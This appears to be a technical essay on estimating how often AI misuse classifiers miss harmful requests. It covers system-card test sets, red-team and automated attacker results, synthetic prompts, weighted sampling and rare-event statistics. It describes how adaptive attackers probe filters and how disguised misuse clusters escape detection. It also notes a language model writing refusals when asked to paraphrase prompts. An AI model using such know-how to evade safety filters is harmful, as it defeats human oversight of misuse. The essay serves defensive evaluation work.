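AI companies combine several kinds of test cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three sources for its misuse monitor, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

- borderline or plausibly high-risk cases based on real traffic;
- conversations that its investigators want the monitor to catch;
- synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI has not seen in real traffic.

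Subject experts and employees checked the examples. OpenAI describes the set as challenging by design, so the error rate on it does not estimate the miss rate for all misuse.

OpenAI also had outside groups test the model and its safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, selected the requests for its test and found that the protected system refused 82.9% of those it should refuse, missing about one in six, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

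Anthropic measured the recall of Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers on a fixed set of harmful examples and reports that they "fully saturate this evaluation". In the same document, the company says it does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. These statements are compatible because a classifier can catch every example in a fixed set and still miss harmful requests outside it.

For some other tests, Anthropic sampled real traffic and had a language model grade it. This comes closest to measuring error rates on real use. But part of the sample consisted of conversations that the company's monitoring probes had flagged, and that part cannot include requests the probes missed.

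Anthropic tests for adaptation directly with an automated attacker that gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, sees which requests the filter blocks, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. Outside testers also spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1. They found no technique that worked across many kinds of request, and no complete working exploit using Fable 5.1 alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports the number of serious weaknesses that human testers found per thousand queries, along with refusal rates in the first week of real use. These attack results measure how well a filter withstands a given amount of effort to defeat it, not the share of ordinary misuse it misses.

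Public collections of labelled text are also common. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports F1 scores for its larger model of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists several more sets. However, the labels in these sets contain errors. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight prompts that a detector had flagged despite a harmless label, and one was plainly a harmful request. Eight prompts are far too few to estimate an error rate, but even rare errors matter here. If 0.1% of the harmless labels in the running example were wrong, the data for the harmless mixture would include about ten harmful requests, twice as many as the whole disguised cluster.

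No published evaluation of a misuse classifier appears to use a test set drawn from a fitted Gaussian mixture or kernel density estimate. Companies may do this internally, but the system cards and papers above do not mention it.

The nearest match is *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which fits Gaussian mixtures to a classifier's internal activations on harmful text. It uses the mixture to define a region of harmful inputs, then checks mathematically whether the classifier would pass anything in that region. This avoids the sampling noise of a generated test set. But the region excludes the most unusual harmful examples, those with activations below the 5th percentile of the fitted density. In the running example, the disguised cluster makes up exactly 5% of misuse, so a cutoff like this could remove all of it.

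### Test prompts written by language models

Developers get most of their synthetic examples from language models. A developer describes a kind of misuse, and the model writes requests that fit the description. The output is already text, so developers can run the whole classifier on it and a person can check it. Unlike a mixture or kernel generator, a language model can also be told to write examples of misuse that nobody has yet seen in real traffic.

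In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), several language models receive a definition of a risk and write pairs of training examples, one harmful and one harmless but similar in wording. In later steps, models write variations on existing examples, extend the set to other languages and verify the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* also pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic, for every harmful subcategory on its list.

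Coverage is still a problem, though for different reasons. A language model working from definitions covers the categories the developer defined, in the wording the model tends to use. It leaves out disguises that fit no definition, much as a mixture loses a cluster that has no component of its own. When the model varies existing examples, its output stays close to them, as a kernel generator's does. The number of examples of each kind depends on the developer's instructions and the model's tendencies, so an average miss rate over them does not describe any real population of requests.

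Language models can also introduce wrong labels. Leong used one to paraphrase harmful prompts, then read a sample of the results. In 14% to 20% of them, the model had written a refusal instead, which stayed in the data set labeled as a harmful prompt. If such refusals made up 17% of a test set, a classifier that correctly passed all of them and missed 2% of the real misuse would have a measured miss rate of about 19%. In another part of the study, the software cut long prompts to their first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of 300 supposedly harmful examples.

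## What evidence can support a claim about rare misses?

Counting a filter's misses on real, correctly labelled misuse takes fewer assumptions than any other method, but it needs a great many requests. Several other methods can support stronger claims with the same data, each by assuming something about requests that nobody has seen.

### Counting misses on real requests

Suppose a filter catches all n misuse requests in a random sample. With a true miss rate of p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

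p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For five requests, the size of the disguised cluster in the running example, the approximation is poor and the exact bound is the 45% given earlier. Larger samples do better, but a company that samples its traffic at random has to label many harmless requests to find them:

| Misuse requests, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Requests to label at a 1% base rate | Requests to label at a 0.05% base rate |
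|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 6 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 million | 60 million |

A good filter can also fail such a test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the third row, it has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a miss. If it misses one, the company needs about 4,700 requests to support the same claim.

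The requests must also be independent draws. If ten users each sent ten near-identical requests, the sample gives little more information than ten independent requests would, and the bound is closer to 26% than to 3%.

If a classifier catches all of a million generated misuse requests, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.0003%, but only for misuse as the generator produces it. If the generator leaves out the cluster of disguised requests, the real miss rate could still be 5%.

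### Sampling real traffic unevenly

Most of the labelling effort goes into harmless requests. The company can reduce this effort by labelling a larger share of the suspicious requests, if it knows the probability that each request is selected. It then weights every labelled request by one over that probability.

For example, suppose a second model sorts a million requests into two groups, and the company labels 1,000 from each:

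| Group | Requests | Labelled | Each one stands for | Misuse found | Missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| All others | 990,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate for the first group is 4,000 misuse requests, of which the filter missed 200. The single miss in the second group stands for 990 more. The estimated miss rate is therefore

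(200 + 990) / (4,000 + 990) = 24%.

Without that one request, the estimate would have been 5%. Even if the second group contains 990 misuse requests, about 37% of samples of 1,000 will include none of them. An exact 95% interval for one case in 1,000 corresponds to between 25 and 5,500 such requests in the group, or miss rates between 5.6% and 60%. The weighted estimate is valid but very imprecise, because it depends on one real case.

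Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy, which is a base rate rather than a miss rate, but the sampling works the same way. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

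views × (risk score + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that keeps every item within reach, even if its risk score is close to zero. For the same number of labels, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the risk score to select items can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score directly narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it directly, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights. A risk score that got worse over time widened the interval less, by up to 63%, and added almost no bias because the weights still matched the true selection probabilities.

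Wrong labels are a bigger danger. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half the violations it reports are false. In the worked example above, that error rate would cause the model to mislabel, on average, one harmless request as misuse among the 1,000 labelled from the second group. The company found only one misuse request in that sample, so someone would have to check it carefully before reporting a miss rate of 24%.

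More elaborate methods set the selection probabilities automatically. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) update these probabilities as labels come in, for problems where only one case in a million belongs to the rare class. They prove that the estimates converge to the true value as the number of labels grows.

All these methods fail for requests that have no chance of selection. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which applies weighted sampling to rare image categories, states that the sampling probability must be above zero wherever real cases occur. A company that samples only flagged requests, or only those in English, breaks this condition, and weighting cannot account for the requests it excluded. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of how well a model finds mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, weights its one reviewed miss to stand for 4.9 cases. But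 its rates cover only the reports that an earlier stage selected, so they omit any pregnancy that stage overlooked.

A floor like Pinterest's ε removes the formal problem, but the sample will still rarely include a disguised request with a low risk score. When it does, labellers also have to recognise the request as misuse.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of misses does not distinguish requests the filter barely caught from those it caught easily. Extreme value theory uses this difference by extrapolating from the most extreme values in the data to values beyond them.

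Suppose a filter scores requests for harmlessness and passes anything above 10. Among 1,000 misuse requests, ten score above 4, one scores above 6 and none scores above 10. Counting the misses gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate. If the tail is exponential, the tenfold drop between 4 and 6 repeats every two points, so only one misuse request in 100,000 should score above 10.

That estimate is 300 times lower than the bound, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that the decline continues at the same pace from 6 to 10. A power law through the same two points would give a miss rate of about one in 18,000, more than five times the estimate. If a rare disguise scores 12 because the filter does not recognise it at all, neither curve will predict it.

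*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses extreme value theory to set a classifier's threshold for a target miss rate well below 1/N, where N is the number of harmful examples in the training data. Methods that make no assumptions about the tail cannot guarantee a rate that low. With 100 harmful examples, the strictest threshold these methods can justify lies just beyond the most extreme example, which gives only 9.5% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

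Gruffaz and colleagues therefore move the threshold further out. Their program takes roughly the √N most extreme harmful examples and measures their average distance beyond the next most extreme example. At their 95% setting, it multiplies this distance by three and adds the result to the most extreme value. If a test suggests that the tail has an upper limit, the program estimates that limit and puts the threshold there instead.

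The theory requires a light tail that quickly approaches its limiting shape. The paper describes its assumptions as difficult, and sometimes impossible, to verify, and treats the theorem mainly as motivation for the method. The program also needs clean labels, because a single harmless case labelled as harmful can move the threshold a long way. It implicitly assumes that each feature's values form a single cluster, and the paper suggests clustering the data first if they don't. An undiscovered, disguised cluster would break that assumption.

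One test uses records of about 303,000 Brazilian public employees, 428 of them in the corruption class. Each test fold held about 86 corrupt and 60,500 other employees. One of the best versions missed an average of 0.1 corrupt employees per fold, or a little over 0.1%, which meets the target of staying below 1/N (about 0.3% here). But the experiment cannot confirm that the true miss rate meets the target, because the folds all come from the same 428 cases, and even a perfect score on 428 independent cases would only put an upper bound of 0.7% on the miss rate.

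That version also flagged 98% of harmless employees, clearing only 957 of the 60,500 in each fold. On credit-card fraud, the best version missed an average of 0.2 frauds per fold but cleared only about 9% of legitimate transactions. Such classifiers could help pick out a few cases that are almost certainly harmless, but no company could run a filter that blocks nine in ten ordinary requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They study language models that give harmful answers rather than filters that miss harmful requests. A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. They call this the *elicitation probability* and forecast how large it will be for the riskiest query in the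 deployment.

The method transforms each query's probability p of getting a harmful answer into the score −ln(−ln p), then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters, as the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by the same factor, giving 2.25 and then 1.69. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore get a harmful answer about 2% of the time.

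Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of worst-query risk on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

They compared the method with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, which is essentially a Gaussian generator with one component. The normal distribution gave an underestimate 72% of the time. Its forecasts of how often a query's probability would exceed a high threshold were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with six or seven for the line through the ten highest scores. This is good evidence that a model fitted to the bulk of the data predicts the tail poorly.

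The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the ten highest scores already reflect the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt, and they tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. A safety team could apply the method to its filter's scores, but the experiments used only language models, so any claim that it would work as well there is untested. A tenfold error is also large for a safety claim. If the forecast were 0.1%, a true value of 1% would be quite possible, and the true value would sometimes be higher.

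### Simulating rare failures in stages

If a tester can generate inputs cheaply but failures are very rare, most of the computing time goes into inputs that the classifier handles correctly. *Subset simulation* avoids this by dividing one rare event into several common ones. The program draws a large number of inputs and keeps the tenth that lie closest to failure. It generates new inputs around those, keeps the closest tenth again, and repeats until it reaches actual failures. A failure probability of one in 100,000 then becomes five steps with a probability of one in ten each:

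0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about 100,000 samples, whereas plain random sampling would need ten million for a relative error of 10%. The difficulty is measuring how close an input is to failure.

Wang and colleagues tested standard subset simulation on a classifier of handwritten digits, adding random disturbances to 100 images. A million disturbances per image gave an average true failure rate of 0.40%. Standard subset simulation estimated 0.96%, which they attribute to badly chosen intermediate thresholds. Their own method, SCARCE, learns a measure of closeness from labelled failures and successes, and its best versions estimated 0.40%. But they chose those versions by comparing many candidates with the known failure rates on other images. When failures are too rare to count, a tester has no known rate to compare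 with and might not notice an error like the standard method's.

SCARCE has a statistical guarantee, but it points the wrong way for a safety claim. Under its assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ true probability / δ.

At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true failure probability. An estimate of one in 100,000 therefore implies a true probability of at least one in two million. The company needs to know how large the true probability could be, but the guarantee sets no upper limit.

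Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attackers get a language model to produce unsafe answers. They measured closeness using the internal activations of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and corrected the result with a calibration factor from labelled data. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28%. With a second style of attack, the old calibration gave an error of about 42%. Recalibrating with new labelled data reduced the error to 2.9%, so the method depends on having real examples of each new attack.

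They also chose the share of attackers among users rather than measuring it. In general, subset simulation assumes that the input distribution is right and that the simulation's steps reach every kind of failure. If a tester ran it on a fitted Gaussian mixture, the resulting failure probability would therefore leave out any cluster the mixture had lost.

### Correcting predictions with real labels

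*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many cheap predictions, such as a language model's judgement of whether a request is harmful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general estimate. Write Z for the human label, g for the prediction and λ for the weight on the predictions:

estimate = λ × (average of g on unlabelled requests) + (average of Z − λg on labelled requests).

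The first part uses the predictions, and the second corrects their errors. For any fixed λ, the result is unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of the requests that its filter passed were really misuse. A language model judges 0.30% of 100,000 passed requests to be misuse. In a separate random sample of 2,000, it marks seven and people mark five. With λ = 1, the estimate is

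0.30% + (5 − 7)/2,000 = 0.20%.

If the model and the people agree on four of these requests, the correction depends on four disagreements, three requests the model wrongly marked and one it missed. The standard error is about 0.10 percentage points, barely better than the 0.11 from the human labels alone. Another million predictions would hardly change this, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction.

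*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions explaining half the variation in the outcome roughly halve the number of labels needed. Five labelled requests from a rare cluster would then be about as informative as ten without predictions. But the paper also finds noticeable departures from its formulas with fewer than 20 labels. Rare events can cause problems even in larger samples. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to decide which cases to label, reports that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on one data set with rare events. One likely reason is that a sample with no rare errors makes the predictions look more reliable than they are.

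Ordinary prediction-powered inference also requires real inputs. Its correction accounts for errors in the predicted labels, but not for differences between generated and real requests. *PERRY* (2025), which evaluates decision policies using synthetic data, makes the same distinction and uses a different method when both the inputs and the outcomes are synthetic.

### Adding generated data to a real sample

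Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, allow the synthetic data to be arbitrarily bad. Their method, GESPI, extends the approach of Bashari, Lotan and colleagues' *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) from prediction sets to many other statistical procedures. It runs the same procedure three times:

- on the real data at the chosen error level, say 5%;
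- on the real data at a slightly looser level, say 7%;
- on the real and synthetic data together at 5%.

The first two results limit how much the third can affect the final answer. That answer always lies between the two answers from real data, so the error rate cannot exceed 7%, regardless of the synthetic data.

The same limits restrict how much the synthetic data can help. If the filter catches all five real requests in a group, the upper bound on its miss rate is 45% at the 5% level and 41% at the 7% level. GESPI can therefore lower the bound from 45% to 41% at best, even with a billion generated requests. With 100 real requests, all caught, it can lower the bound from 3.0% to 2.6% at best.

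These safeguards are necessary because people cannot judge synthetic data well by eye. In one experiment, generated images of Siberian huskies looked good, but prediction sets based on them contained the right answer only about 60% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, consider the case where there are no real data for the question. They point out that inference then requires an assumption that links the synthetic data to reality. They assume that the new task is *exchangeable* with earlier tasks that have both real and synthetic data, meaning that the order of the tasks carries no information. The tester measures the gap between the real and synthetic results in each earlier task, then shifts and widens the new task's interval to allow for gaps of that size.

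When Tan and Zrnic treated language-model answers as real survey responses, only 3% of the intervals contained the true value. After correction, 97% did, but the intervals were typically about 30 points wide on a 100-point scale. For the rates at which AI models win human comparisons, intervals from an automatic judge contained the true value for 19% of models before correction and for all of them after.

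A safety team could treat each known kind of misuse as a task. With 19 earlier kinds, the chance that a new one has a larger gap than all of them is at most 1 in 20, if the new kind is exchangeable with the old ones. That condition is unlikely to hold if attackers chose a new disguise because the filter caught the old ones. The team would also need enough real requests of every earlier kind to measure the gaps accurately. Even then, the guarantee is an average over tasks, so it can fail for one disguise while holding for most.

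### What a fitted generator is still good for

Comparing two filters is easier than measuring either one's miss rate, because the generated data only have to favour the better filter. Suppose filter A catches five real misuse requests that filter B misses, and B catches none that A misses. If the filters were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is significant at the 5% level. With four such requests, the chance would be 6.25%, which is too high to be significant at that level. At a looser level of 7%, GESPI would accept four as enough evidence that A is better if a test on the real and generated requests together also favoured A.

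The generated data can still favour the wrong filter. If the generator omits the disguised cluster and only B catches those requests, A may look better. In Steinbuss and Böhm's benchmark, one detector came first or last depending on how they generated the outliers. Anyone comparing filters this way should therefore state which kinds of misuse the comparison covers and test several generator settings.

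A generator is also useful for stress tests, in which the tester chooses the conditions instead of estimating them. In the running example, the miss rate would exceed 10% if the disguise made up more than 8.2% of misuse. This test doesn't require an estimate of how common the disguise is, so five real examples are enough to start with. The tester could also widen the components or make the tails heavier, and should report each change with the result.

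Finding failures takes the fewest assumptions of the three, because one example can prove that a weakness exists. A tester might vary a request that the filter missed to see which similar requests it also misses. Jones and colleagues describe two limits of searching for rare behaviour by optimisation, and both apply here. A search can turn up failures that are too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss others by looking in the wrong place, so finding no failures is weak evidence of safety.

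A miss on a generated point suggests a weakness but doesn't prove one, because the point may not correspond to any possible request or may have the wrong label. To confirm the weakness, a tester has to write an actual request with those properties, check that it is harmful, and send it through the complete filter. If the filter lets it through, the company has a real weakness to fix, even if the generator is flawed. The company should keep that request out of the random sample it uses to estimate the miss rate, because the tester picked it for being a miss.
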